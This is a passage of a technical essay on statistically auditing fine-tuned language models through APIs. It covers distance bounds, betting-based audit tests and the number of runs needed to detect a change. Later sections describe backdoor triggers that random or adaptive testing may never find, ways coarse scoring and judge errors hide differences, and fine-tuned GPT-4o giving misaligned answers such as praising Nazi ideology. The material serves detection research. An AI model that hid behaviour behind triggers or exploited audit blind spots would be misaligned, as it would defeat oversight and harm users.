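where $x_i$ is the prompt the tester sends at run $i$. Suppose a tester uses prompts with a distance of 0.001 and switches to the one with 0.05 only after an odd answer, which the reference model gives in 2% of audits. The ordinary prompts contribute at most 0.25 to the sum. The unusual one contributes at most 0.02 × 250 × 0.05 = 0.25, so the cap is 0.5. Prompts that the tester would almost never send to the reference model hardly affect it.

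### Two models at the same distance

Whether a battery of tests comes close to its upper bound depends on how the models differ, as it does for the tokens of a single response. For example, two fine-tuned models might each have a total variation distance of 0.01 from its reference on a single run.

The first model includes a telltale phrase in 1% of its responses. The reference model never writes it, and the two otherwise behave identically. In 250 runs of the first model, the phrase appears at least once with probability $1-0.99^{250}$, or about 0.92. An auditor who raises the alarm whenever the phrase appears therefore attains the cap exactly, with no false alarms.

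The second fine-tuned model answers "heads" with probability 0.51 when asked for a coin toss, compared with 0.50 for the reference model. The cap for 250 runs is again 0.92, but the actual separation is about 0.13. The fine-tuned model gives 2.5 more heads on average, while the number of heads typically varies by about 8 from one set of 250 runs to the next. The best guesser would be right 56% of the time, compared with 96% for the telltale phrase.

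No other analysis of the same tosses could do better. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) shows that for repeated samples from one distribution, the count of each output preserves the whole separation between the two models. Every ordering of the same counts has the same probability ratio between the models, so the order adds no evidence.

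### Kullback-Leibler divergence and Pinsker's inequality

To find a better cap for the coin, we need a measure of difference that accumulates in a simple way. One is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when $P$ produces the output. Probabilities of independent runs multiply, so their logarithms add. The divergence for $m$ independent runs is therefore exactly $m$ times the divergence for one. For an adaptive tester, we add up the divergences of the prompts sent and average the total over conversations with the model that $P$ describes.

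Pinsker's inequality turns the total into a cap on separation:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12 D(P\|Q)}.$$

Its proof reduces the problem to a coin. Take the event with the largest gap in probability, and record only whether it happens. This keeps the total variation distance the same and can't increase the divergence. If the event has probability $a$ under $P$ and $b$ under $Q$, with $a>b$, then the divergence between the two recorded outcomes is

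$$\int_b^a\frac{a-t}{t(1-t)}\,dt\;\ge\;4\int_b^a(a-t)\,dt\;=\;2(a-b)^2,$$

because $t(1-t)$ is never more than ¼. Since $a-b$ is the total variation distance, rearranging gives the inequality.

For the coin, the divergence is about 0.0002 per toss, or 0.05 for 250 tosses. Pinsker's inequality caps the separation at $\sqrt{0.025}$, or about 0.16, which is close to the true value of 0.13. Like the separation, this cap grows only with the square root of the number of runs.

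The divergence also adds up over the tokens within a response, which makes a large difference for long texts. In the earlier example, fine-tuning raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.501 at each of 500 tokens. The bisimilarity distance was 0.39 for one response. The cap based on it gets looser with each further response in this example, and for 250 responses it is indistinguishable from 1. The divergence is about 0.000002 per token and 0.25 for all 125,000 tokens, so Pinsker's inequality gives a cap of 0.35. The actual separation is about 0.28.

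Pinsker's inequality does not help with the telltale phrase. If $P$ is the fine-tuned model, the divergence is infinite, because the reference model gives the phrase a probability of 0. If $P$ is the reference model, the divergence is about 2.5 for 250 runs, which gives a cap of 1.12. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality is better in such cases because it caps the total variation distance at $\sqrt{1-e^{-D}}$, which is below 1 whenever the divergence $D$ is finite. Here the cap is 0.96, close to the true distance of 0.92. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality is tighter when the divergence is below about 1.594, and Bretagnolle-Huber is tighter above that.

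### How many runs does a tester need?

Caps can rule out success, but a tester who is planning an audit also wants to know when a battery will be large enough. The Hellinger distance $H$ helps with both. One common definition is

$$H^2(P,Q)=1-\sum_x\sqrt{P(x)\,Q(x)}.$$

The sum measures how much the two distributions overlap, and it multiplies over independent runs. After $m$ runs the overlap is $(1-H^2)^m$, and the separation lies between two limits that Avital and colleagues recall:

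$$1-(1-H^2)^m\;\le\;\text{separation}\;\le\;\sqrt{1-(1-H^2)^{2m}}.$$

The upper limit is small when $m$ is far below $1/H^2$, and the lower limit is close to 1 once $m$ is several times $1/H^2$. Reliable detection therefore takes on the order of $1/H^2$ runs. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) states this classical result for a guesser who must be wrong less than 10% of the time.

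The squared Hellinger distance is about $d/2$ for a telltale phrase and about $d^2/2$ for a nearly fair coin. The number of runs is therefore of order $1/d$ in one case and $1/d^2$ in the other. Calculating the number of runs that let the best guesser be right 90% of the time gives:

| Total variation distance for one run | Runs needed, telltale phrase | Runs needed, shifted coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | about 160 |
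| 0.01 | 161 | about 16,400 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 | about 1.6 million |

At a distance of 0.001, an auditor could plausibly afford the tests for the telltale phrase, but would struggle to justify 1.6 million calls to a paid API for a single prompt.

Lowering the error rate takes relatively few extra runs. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) starts from the known result that, when both models are equally likely beforehand, an error rate of $e$ takes on the order of $\ln(1/e)/H^2$ samples. For the phrase that appears in 1% of responses, the guesser needs 161 runs to reach a 10% error rate and 390 to reach 1%.

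They also show that this rule can fail when one model is much more likely than the other before testing. Their example compares a coin that never lands on heads with one that sometimes does, just as an honest model never produces the telltale phrase and a fine-tuned one sometimes does. Suppose only one provider in 1,000 has fine-tuned its model. An auditor who trusted every provider would be wrong 0.1% of the time, and could reduce that to 0.01% with 230 runs per provider. If only one provider in 1,000 is honest, an auditor who suspected every provider would also be wrong 0.1% of the time, but would need 917 runs per provider to reduce that to 0.01%. A single appearance of the phrase proves that a model is fine-tuned, whereas the only evidence of honesty is a long series of responses without it, which has to be longer when honest providers are rarer.

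### What determines the rate of growth

The single-run distance gives an upper bound on a battery's separation but doesn't determine how fast the separation grows with the number of runs. Kontorovich proved that the separation is at least about 0.18 times the square root of the sum of the squared single-run distances, as long as that square root is at most 1. For 250 runs with a total variation distance of exactly 0.01, this gives a minimum of 0.028, while the coupling argument gives a maximum of 0.92. He also used the examples of a rare output and a nearly fair coin to prove that any formula based only on single-run distances must leave a gap between the minimum and maximum that grows with the square root of the number of runs.

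Even that minimum requires the exact total variation distance. The bisimilarity distance may be larger, so it can't guarantee any separation, as the early and late choice example showed.

The missing information is how strong the evidence from each output is. Avital and colleagues give an output $x$ the score

$$U(x)=\frac{P(x)-Q(x)}{P(x)+Q(x)}.$$

A guesser who starts at 50:50 and sees $x$ should assign $P$ a probability of $\tfrac12(1+U(x))$. A telltale phrase has a score of 1 or −1 because it identifies the model with certainty. A toss of the shifted coin has a score of about 0.01 or −0.01, which moves the guesser only to about 50.5% or 49.5%.

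If the outputs come from each model half the time, the average size of the score is exactly the total variation distance $d$, and the average squared score is between one and two times the squared Hellinger distance. The average squared score therefore determines, up to a constant factor, how many runs are needed for reliable detection. Since scores never exceed 1 in size, it is between $d^2$ and $d$. The shifted coin is at the bottom of this range because every toss gives equally weak evidence. The telltale phrase is close to the top because all the evidence comes from a few decisive outputs. A behavioural distance therefore can't predict how fast a battery's separation will grow without the squared Hellinger distance or a bound on it.

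A limit on how strongly any single output favors one model can serve as such a bound. If no response is more than twice as likely under one model as under the other, no score exceeds ⅓ in absolute value, and the average squared score is at most $d/3$. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) derives the exact worst case for an adaptive tester when both the total variation distance and the likelihood ratio are limited. For 250 runs with a distance of 0.01 and a ratio of at most 2, its theorem lowers the cap from 0.92 to about 0.64.

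For small batteries, even the Hellinger distance isn't enough to determine the separation. A telltale phrase that appears in 0.01% of responses and the coin that shifts from 0.50 to 0.51 have almost equal squared Hellinger distances, at about 0.00005. After 10,000 runs, their separations are also similar, at 0.63 for the phrase and 0.68 for the coin. But after 25 runs, the coin's separation is 0.04, 16 times the phrase's 0.0025.

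Avital and colleagues found a formula that handles both cases. Up to a constant factor, the separation after $m$ runs is the smaller of 1 and

$$\min_{A}\left\{m\sum_{x\in A}|P(x)-Q(x)|+\sqrt{m\sum_{x\notin A}\frac{(P(x)-Q(x))^2}{P(x)+Q(x)}}\right\},$$

where $A$ ranges over all sets of outputs. The best choice of $A$ contains the outputs with large scores, whose contribution grows in proportion to the number of runs. The contribution of the others grows with its square root. As the battery gets larger, more outputs move into the second group, because the tester has seen enough of them for random variation in their counts to matter.

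## How much do restricted observations lower the bound?

Restricted observations can lower the bound to 0. The bounds so far allow for a tester who uses everything in a response, but most tests keep only a pass or fail, a toxicity score or a judge's verdict. For such a test, every bound can use the total variation distance between the two models' scores instead of the distance between their responses. The distance between scores is never larger and can be much smaller. It is 0 if the models get each score equally often, even if they word nearly every response differently.

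### Distances over a class of properties

Choose a class $\mathcal C$ of properties, and write $\varphi(s)$ for the value of property $\varphi$ when the system starts in state $s$. If the property is an event, its value is its probability. The distance over the class is the largest gap that any of its members shows:

$$d_{\mathcal C}(s,t)=\sup_{\varphi\in\mathcal C}|\varphi(s)-\varphi(t)|.$$

The largest gap between two models over a class of properties is the bisimilarity distance if the class contains every formula of the quantitative logic, and the total variation distance if it contains every event about a single run. Removing properties from the class leaves fewer candidates for the largest gap, so the distance falls or stays the same.

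Daca and colleagues built their framework on this formula, using different classes of events about one run. Their smallest classes contain only single traces, such as the event that the text starts with "yes no yes", and their largest contains all events. Intermediate classes contain events that a finite automaton with a limited number of states can recognise, or events that linear temporal logic (LTL) can express with operators such as "next", "until" and "always".

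Take the earlier pair of models that write "yes" with probability 0.5 and 0.6 at every step, and suppose they never stop. Working out the distances from the definitions gives:

| Class of events | Distance |
|---|---|
| What the first token is | 0.10 |
| The text starts with a given sequence | 0.11 |
| Which tokens keep appearing forever | 0 |
| Whatever an automaton with 26 states can recognise | about 0.67 or more |
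| LTL with only "next", "and", "or" and "not" | 1 |
| All events | 1 |

The third class can't tell these two models apart because both are certain to keep writing both words. It also couldn't tell apart ordinary language models, whose responses all finish with the end token.

The 26-state automaton keeps a score that starts at 5, rises by 1 for each "yes" and falls by 1 for each "no", and it stops when the score reaches 25 or 0. The score reaches 25 before 0 with probability 0.20 for the reference model and 0.87 for the fine-tuned model, a gap of 0.67. The automaton usually stops after around 100 tokens, and the best possible test on exactly 100 tokens has a gap of 0.69, so in this example the limit on memory reduces the gap very little.

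Daca and colleagues note that the fragment of LTL with only "next" and the logical connectives, without "until" and "always", gives the same distance as full LTL. This fragment can describe every event about a text's first $n$ tokens, and such events can approximate any event about an endless text as closely as we like when $n$ is large enough.

The number of properties in a class therefore doesn't predict its distance well. The infinitely many starting sequences together give a distance of only 0.11, while a single counting rule gives 0.67. Distances for small classes are also easier to estimate. No algorithm can estimate the total variation distance from runs alone in general, but there are only finitely many automata of a given size, so a tester could in principle estimate the gap for each and take the largest.

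### Why scoring cannot add information

Suppose a judge reads a response $x$ and returns verdict $v$ with probability $K(v\mid x)$. The judge may be a fixed rule, a person or another language model, and may give different verdicts on the same text. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two models' distributions over responses, and $p_K$ and $q_K$ the resulting distributions over verdicts. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
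\mathrm{TV}(p_K,q_K)&=\tfrac12\sum_v\Bigl|\sum_x K(v\mid x)\bigl(p(x)-q(x)\bigr)\Bigr|\\
&\le\tfrac12\sum_v\sum_x K(v\mid x)\,|p(x)-q(x)|=\mathrm{TV}(p,q),
\end{aligned}$$

where the last step holds because the judge's probabilities for each response add up to 1. This is the data-processing inequality for total variation distance. Couplings give an even shorter proof. Run the two models jointly so that their responses differ as rarely as possible, and give the judge the same random draws for both. Whenever the responses agree, so do the verdicts.

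The proof assumes that the judge sees only the response. If the judge also sees how long the API took to reply, that time has to count as part of the output, and it may differ between models that write identical text.

A verdict loses information when it covers some responses that are more likely under the reference model and others that are more likely under the fine-tuned one. Suppose two models answer a question whose correct answer is 12, and the test records only whether the answer is right:

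| Response | Reference | Fine-tuned | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is 12 | 0.63 | 0.07 | pass |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.63 | pass |
| The answer is 14 | 0.27 | 0.03 | fail |
| 14 | 0.03 | 0.27 | fail |

The total variation distance between the responses is 0.80, so one response is usually enough to identify the model. But both models pass 70% of the time, so the distance between their pass/fail verdicts is 0, and no number of verdicts can tell them apart. A test that recorded only whether the response was a full sentence would keep the distance at 0.80, since the reference model writes a full sentence 90% of the time and the fine-tuned model 10%.

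Errors by the judge reduce the distance further. If a judge gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, every gap in pass rate shrinks to 80% of its size. Such errors can make rare behaviour much harder to detect. In the last section's example, a phrase appeared in 1% of the fine-tuned model's responses and none of the reference model's, so a guesser could name the model correctly 90% of the time after 161 runs. This judge would report the phrase in 10.8% of the fine-tuned model's responses and 10% of the reference model's. The gap falls only from 0.01 to 0.008, but the guesser now needs about 9,600 runs for the same accuracy, because nearly all reports of the phrase are false.

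A tester who keeps several scores for each response has to consider them together. Suppose the reference model is polite half the time and correct half the time, independently, while the fine-tuned model is either both or neither, with equal probability. Each score has the same distribution under both models, so the distance between the models is 0 on either score alone. The total variation distance for the two scores together is 0.5, because the fine-tuned model never gives a polite wrong answer or a rude right one. The bound for a battery of scores must therefore use the distance between complete records, which can be larger than the distance for any single score.

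### Limits on depth and horizon

König and Mika-Michalski define a distance using only formulas with at most $n$ nested "next" operators, and prove that it is never larger than the result of $n$ rounds of the fixed-point iteration. For a language model, $n$ nested operators reach $n$ tokens into the response. The gap between two models on any such formula is therefore at most $\delta_n$, the same bound as for tests that read the first $n$ tokens of one response.

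How much a limit on observation length lowers the bound depends on when the differences appear. A system that switches from a to b with probability 0.001 per step is at distance 1 from one that always shows a, but over 100 steps the distance is about 0.10. If two models write identical text for 300 tokens and then diverge completely, a test that cuts responses off at 100 tokens has a separation of 0, no matter what it scores or how often it is run.

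### Limits on the logic's operators

Removing an operator from the logic may change nothing, because the remaining operators can sometimes replace it. An earlier logic by Desharnais and co-authors allowed any function that never enlarges a difference. *Modal Characterisations of Behavioral Pseudometrics* (Deng, Du and Gebler, 2015) shows that two such functions, negation and subtraction of a constant, are enough if the logic also has the minimum and a "next" operator for each action. The result also covers systems that combine random moves with choices that have no assigned probabilities.

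The point at which a formula averages matters more. Deng and colleagues use two kinds of formula, one for states and one for probability distributions over states. With only the second kind, they get a logic for a coarser distance, a graded version of distribution-based bisimulation. For the early and late choice, the formula that separated the two systems took the smaller of the probabilities of b and c in each middle state and then averaged. If we average the probabilities first and then take the smaller, the result is 0.5 for both systems. We can measure this second quantity with new runs from the start, without copying a middle state.

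*Quantitative Graded Semantics and Spectra of Behavioural Metrics* (Forster, Schröder and colleagues, 2023) shows when a smaller logic still gives the whole of some known distance, for a wide range of systems. Its framework, graded semantics, specifies what an observer can learn about a system in each number of steps. The choices include traces, full step-by-step behaviour and many options in between, and each has its own distance. If the logic's operators are compatible with the choice, and all of a formula's constants sit under the same number of "next" operators, then the formula's gap is at most that distance.

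Their criterion for reaching the full distance works by induction on the number of steps. The logic's constants must account for all distances between behaviours of zero steps. If a set of formulas accounts for the distances at $n$ steps, the formulas made by putting "next" operators in front of them must account for the distances at $n+1$. Sometimes the induction needs a stronger assumption, for example that for any two behaviours, some formula separates them by nearly their full distance and has the value 1 for one of them.

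Some very small logics meet the criterion. In non-probabilistic systems whose labels can be more or less similar, the constant 1 and one "next" operator per label are enough for the trace distance, without "and", "or" or "not".

For probabilistic systems, such a logic may not exist. Suppose a tester treats the synonyms "glad" and "happy" as 0.5 apart. If one model writes each word half the time and another writes "glad" a quarter of the time and "happy" otherwise, the trace distance is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Forster and colleagues prove that when labels can be partly different like this, no logic built from "next" operators that each apply to one formula gives the trace distance for all systems. If a logic never exceeds that distance, its "next" operators can only take weighted averages. They also construct two states at distance $v$ that such a logic can't separate by more than $v^2$, so for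 $v=0.5$ it misses at least half the distance. If tokens count only as equal or different, $v$ is 1 and this problem does not arise. It is an open question whether operators that combine several formulas would help.

Partly different labels can also make the trace distance exceed the step-by-step distance. This never happens in the weighted systems of *Distances for Weighted Transition Systems*, however one measures the difference between two traces. In a probabilistic counterexample from Forster and colleagues, the difference between two traces is their largest difference at any single step. The first labels are 0.5 apart, and the second labels differ completely half the time. Half of the paired traces are 0.5 apart and half are 1 apart, so the trace distance is 0.75. The step-by-step distance is the larger of 0.5 for the first label and an average of 0.5 for what follows, so it is 0.5.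 Adding the differences along a trace, up to a maximum of 1, keeps the trace distance from exceeding the step-by-step distance.

### An audit based on a learned class

Richter, He and colleagues (2024) turned a class-restricted distance into a working audit in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They intended it for a company that wants to know whether further training has changed unrelated behaviour, and for a regulator who certified a model and can now reach it only through an API.

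The audit needs a behaviour score $B$, which gives each prompt and response a number from 0 to 1, such as a toxicity rating. With prompts drawn from some collection, each model has a distribution of scores. Comparing the average scores would be simplest, but two distributions can have the same mean and variance and still differ in their tails, where the worst behaviour is. The audit instead trains a small neural network $\varphi$ to find a function of the score that is high for the baseline model and low for the current one. The "neural net distance" is the largest gap that any network in a class $\Phi$ can produce:

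$$D_\Phi=\sup_{\varphi\in\Phi}\ \mathbb E\bigl[\varphi(b)-\varphi(b')\bigr],$$

where $b$ and $b'$ are the scores of the baseline and current models. The networks' outputs must lie between $-q$ and $q$ for some $q$ below ½, and the class must still contain a network if we scale its output down or reverse its sign.

The null hypothesis, which the audit tries to reject, is that $D_\Phi$ is at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against it. After each prompt, the wealth is multiplied by

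$$\frac{1+\varphi(b)-\varphi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}},$$

where $\varphi$ has trained only on earlier prompts. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of this factor is at most $(1+\varepsilon)/e^\varepsilon$, which is never above 1, so the bets aren't profitable on average. Ville's inequality then says that the wealth ever reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. An auditor who raises the alarm at 20 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, even if they check after every prompt and continue for as long as they like. With no tolerance, 17 successive bets that each gain 20% would be enough.

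Ordinary significance tests lose their guarantee under such repeated checking. Richter and colleagues ran a standard test and a betting test on identical models. The standard test, repeated after each batch, gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of three models, while the betting test's highest rate was 4.2%. With 24 runs per model, those rates amount to two false alarms and one, so the betting test's mathematical guarantee is much better evidence than the experiment.

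The guarantee of detection is weaker. Richter and colleagues prove that the alarm eventually sounds with probability 1 if $D_\Phi$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ and the network learns well enough to keep the wealth growing. But when the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is positive, no network can do this for some distances above $\varepsilon$. Suppose the score is either 0 or 1, the baseline model scores 1 with probability 0.55 and the current model with probability 0.45, independently, and $q$ is 0.4. The neural net distance is then 2 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.08, but the best bet increases the logarithm of the wealth by about 0.01 per prompt before the tolerance is subtracted. With a tolerance of 0.02, the wealth shrinks in the long run, even though the distance is four times the tolerance. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the distance is within the tolerance.

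The toxicity experiments trained Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on unsafe answers and saved 10 versions of each during training. An automated rater scored the toxicity of their continuations of up to 100 tokens. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 samples, the audit detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer samples for those further away. Adding random noise to the scores slowed detection, but the detection rates eventually levelled off at about the same values.

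They also trained Llama 3 on five sets of apparently harmless tasks, such as writing code or classifying sentences, and average toxicity rose. The model trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences was the most toxic, ahead of a model deliberately trained to refuse less. The audit flagged all five when the tolerance was set to 0.0038, the estimated effect of changing Llama's decoding settings, but detection rates fell as the tolerance rose.

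In the translation experiments, the score measured overlap with a correct translation, and the tolerance was the estimated effect of adding examples to Llama 3's prompt. The audit compared Llama 3 with Aya, a multilingual model whose average score was 0.297 against Llama's 0.168, and detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples. For larger versions of both models, the prompt examples had a much larger effect, which raised the tolerance from 0.0072 to 0.0604. The audit then found no difference in 600 samples, although the average scores were 0.079 and 0.123. So the result depends heavily on which change the auditor accepts as normal.

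The tolerance is hard to interpret. For two of the fine-tuned Llama versions, the estimated neural net distance kept rising until the prompt collection ran out, so a figure such as 0.0038 depends on the network and the sample size as well as on the models. Richter and colleagues also say that the audit isn't designed to find backdoors, which random prompts rarely trigger. If the score only correlates with the behaviour of interest, an alarm may come from a change in something else.

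The audit puts the theory into practice without using bisimulation, because it looks for a large gap directly and never needs the models' token probabilities. Its distance still fits into the earlier chain of bounds. A function with values between $-q$ and $q$ can't have a gap larger than $2q$ times the total variation distance between the scores. Combining this with the data-processing inequality gives

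$$D_\Phi\;\le\;2q\,\mathrm{TV}(\text{scores})\;\le\;2q\,\mathbb E_x\bigl[\mathrm{TV}(x)\bigr]\;\le\;2q\,\mathbb E_x\bigl[\delta(x)\bigr],$$

where $\mathrm{TV}(x)$ and $\delta(x)$ are the total variation and bisimilarity distances at prompt $x$, and the averages are over the audit's prompts. (Richter and colleagues don't draw this connection.) Since $2q$ is below 1, an alarm at tolerance $\varepsilon$ is evidence that the average bisimilarity distance is above $\varepsilon$ too.

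Later betting audits show how much detection depends on the choice of observation. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) asks an API for random digits, colours or coin flips, since a substitute model is likely to produce them with different frequencies. Audits that learned a score as they went detected cheaper substitutes for a small Qwen model in every run, after 78 to 130 queries. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses a single narrow probe. Its betting test detected a different-sized model from the same family after about 28 queries on average and an unrelated model after about 68, more than 99% of the time in both cases. When only the temperature changed, the test detected the change in less than 1% of 200-query runs, close to its false-positive rate. A tester who changes prompts along the way may also find a failure only after many losing bets, so *Adaptive auditing of AI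 systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) adds a method for detecting failures that emerge partway through.

### What a finite battery certifies

Suppose a tester writes down 100 yes-or-no properties in advance, collects 1,000 independent responses from each model, and checks every response for every property. This gives 200 observed rates. By Hoeffding's inequality, a rate based on $n$ responses is off by $t$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. To make the total probability of any such error at most 5%, we need

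$$200\times 2e^{-2000t^2}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 8000}{2000}}\approx 0.067.$$

With 95% confidence, all 200 rates are within 0.067 of their true values, and all 100 differences between the models are within about 0.13 of theirs. Applying the inequality directly to the differences reduces the 0.13 to 0.09. The properties needn't be independent, because the calculation only adds up error probabilities.

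If the models' observed rates for some property differ by 0.30, the true rates differ by at least 0.17. The average total variation distance and the average bisimilarity distance over the tester's prompts are then both at least 0.17. If no observed difference exceeds 0.05, the true difference for every listed property is at most 0.18, but the full distance could still be as high as 1. The two models that answered "12" in different styles would not differ on any of 100 properties about correctness, even though their total variation distance is 0.80.

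These intervals are also too wide for rare behaviour. If a harmful response appears 30 times in 1,000 from the fine-tuned model and never from the reference, the observed difference is only 0.03. But if both models had the same rate, the chance of all 30 cases coming from one model would be about two in a billion. That is very strong evidence of a difference, even after allowing for 100 properties, so an exact test of this kind is better suited to finding rare harms.

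Lengthening the list of properties adds little statistical error. With 10,000 properties, the same 2,000 responses would give all the differences to within about 0.16. But the tester has to choose the properties before seeing the responses. Someone who picks the most striking difference after reading the responses has in effect searched a far larger list, and should check that difference on new responses. The betting audit does this automatically, because its network always bets on responses it hasn't yet trained on.

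## Does a large distance mean that tests will find the difference?

A large distance does not mean that tests will find the difference, because the distance is only an upper limit on how well tests can separate two models, and a given set of tests may separate them far less well. In Larsen and Skou's *Bisimulation through probabilistic testing*, a tester can distinguish any two non-bisimilar processes almost without error, but only with a test suited to that pair and enough copies of the processes to run it on.

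An auditor has to choose a battery before knowing how the models differ. For any finite battery of prompts, there could be a fine-tuned model that matches the reference on all of them and behaves differently on some other prompt. The battery would then have a separation of 0, however often the auditor ran it.

Even at the right prompt, a large bisimilarity distance does not guarantee that tests will easily tell the models apart. For models with no hidden tokens, the bisimilarity distance over $n$ tokens is at most $2n-1$ times the total variation distance, so a bisimilarity distance of 0.9 over 500 tokens guarantees only that the total variation distance is at least about 0.0009. For models with hidden reasoning, a large bisimilarity distance does not guarantee that the total variation distance is above zero.

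### Which distance belongs in which bound

Suppose a fine-tuned model behaves exactly like its reference except on one input in 10,000, where the two never give the same response. The largest distance over all prompts is 1, while the average is 0.0001. Which figure matters depends on how the tester chooses prompts.

A tester can draw a new prompt at random for each run and record both the prompt and the response. The prompts have the same distribution for both models, so the total variation distance between the models' records of one run is the average over that distribution of their distances at each prompt. The runs are independent, so the cap for repeated runs applies with this average in place of the distance at a single prompt. Below, $d_i$ is the distance at the $i$-th prompt on a fixed list, $\bar d$ is the average distance over a distribution of prompts, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest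 distance over all the prompts a tester may send.

| How the tester chooses prompts | Cap on separation after $m$ runs | Cap in the example, $m$ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| From a list fixed in advance | $1-\prod_i(1-d_i)$ | 0, unless the list includes a rare input |
| At random, with a new draw for each run | $1-(1-\bar d)^m$ | 0.095 |
| By any strategy, including an adaptive one | $1-(1-d_{\max})^m$ | 1 |

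The random tester in the example reaches the cap exactly, because a single response to one of the rare inputs identifies the model. A thousand queries have about a 10% chance of including such an input. If the tester instead draws 100 prompts and runs each 10 times, the chance falls to about 1%, because the repeats add no new inputs.

Suppose instead that a model differs from its reference in a rare output. On every prompt, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a telltale response. The average distance is still 0.0001, and the random tester does exactly as well as before. But the largest distance is now also 0.0001, so no choice of prompts can beat random ones. The gap between the average and the largest distance limits how much a tester could gain by choosing prompts well.

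*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes the same distinction between rare inputs and rare outputs, and notes that most existing work is on finding dangerous inputs. It estimates the probability of rare harmful outputs by importance sampling, which means drawing responses from a version of the model that gives harmful ones more often, then weighting each response to correct for the change. Calculating the weights requires the probability of each response under the original model, which an API that returns only text doesn't provide.

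### When users send the rare inputs more often than testers do

The average distance also depends on whose prompts we average over. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather and then sold to someone who drives only in a snowy region, where conditions that were rare in testing come up on nearly every trip.

Srivastava's theorem concerns a model with a set of trigger inputs. These make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a tester's random queries and at least a fraction $\delta$ of what users send. (Here $\delta$ is a frequency, not the bisimilarity distance.) On all other inputs, the model behaves exactly like a safe one. Each response has a loss from 0 to 1 that measures its harm, and $L$ is the difference between the average loss on triggers and on other inputs. The tester makes $m$ random queries and uses the results to estimate the model's average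 loss in deployment. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models, safe or unsafe, is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The proof starts from the cap for random testers. One query separates the models by at most $\varepsilon$, so $m$ queries separate them by at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Their true average losses are at least $\delta L$ apart. When a record could have come from either model, any estimate must be wrong by at least half that gap for one of them. The bound is conservative, since a more careful version of the last step would replace the 4 with a 2. Srivastava assumes that the safe and unsafe models never give the same response to a trigger, but the bound holds without this assumption, because overlap would only make the models harder to tell apart.

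Suppose triggers make up 1 in 10,000 test queries and 1 in 10 user queries. Suppose also that every response to a trigger has a loss of 1 and every other response has a loss of 0. The two models' true average losses are then 0 and 0.1. The bound on the error is about 0.023 after 1,000 queries and about 0.001 after 30,000.

Adaptive testers can send any input they like, so a similar bound for them requires triggers that nobody can guess. Srivastava considers models whose triggers are scattered at random, so that each new input has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being one, whatever the tester has learned so far. For some model of this kind, the expected error is at least

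$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

This bound is much weaker because scattering the triggers at random also hides them from users, who then meet them at the rate $\varepsilon$ on average instead of $\delta$. In the example, the bound is about 0.00002 after 1,000 queries, a thousandth of the bound for random testing, and it reaches 0 after 10,000.

If triggers occur with frequency $\varepsilon$, then $\ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon$ random queries are enough to find at least one with probability $1-\eta$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, almost that many are also necessary. For triggers with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance and 46,000 for a 99% chance. Srivastava also proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models have triggers that users would meet constantly but that no tester with realistic computing power could find.

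These theorems are about worst cases, and Srivastava notes that they don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. The theorems depend heavily on the assumption that the unsafe model exactly matches a safe one on every input that isn't a trigger.

### How far the effects of fine-tuning spread

Ordinary fine-tuning usually violates that assumption. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five small open models on real chat conversations. They then sent each fine-tuned model the single letter "x" and compared its log probabilities for the first output token with the original model's. This could reveal a change as small as one training step on one conversation, although the prompt was unrelated to the training. Longer prompts worked only slightly better, which suggests that fine-tuning had shifted the models' probabilities for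 almost every prompt.

A shift in probabilities can still be too small to notice in text. The test compared the probabilities directly. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return probabilities. A tester who sees only sampled text might need very many runs to detect the same shift. Detecting the shift also doesn't show whether the model has become more dangerous.

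Harmful behaviour can spread widely too. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes praised Nazi ideology or gave violent advice. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful in ways its developers did not intend. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. At a rate of 20%, a tester who draws questions at random from the set has a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned answer within 14 tries.

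This spread depends on the training data. Models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code didn't become misaligned in this way. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made similar comparisons with eight open-weight models and 13 datasets known to cause broad misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour. So results from these datasets don't show that narrow fine-tuning in general makes harmful behaviour easy to find.

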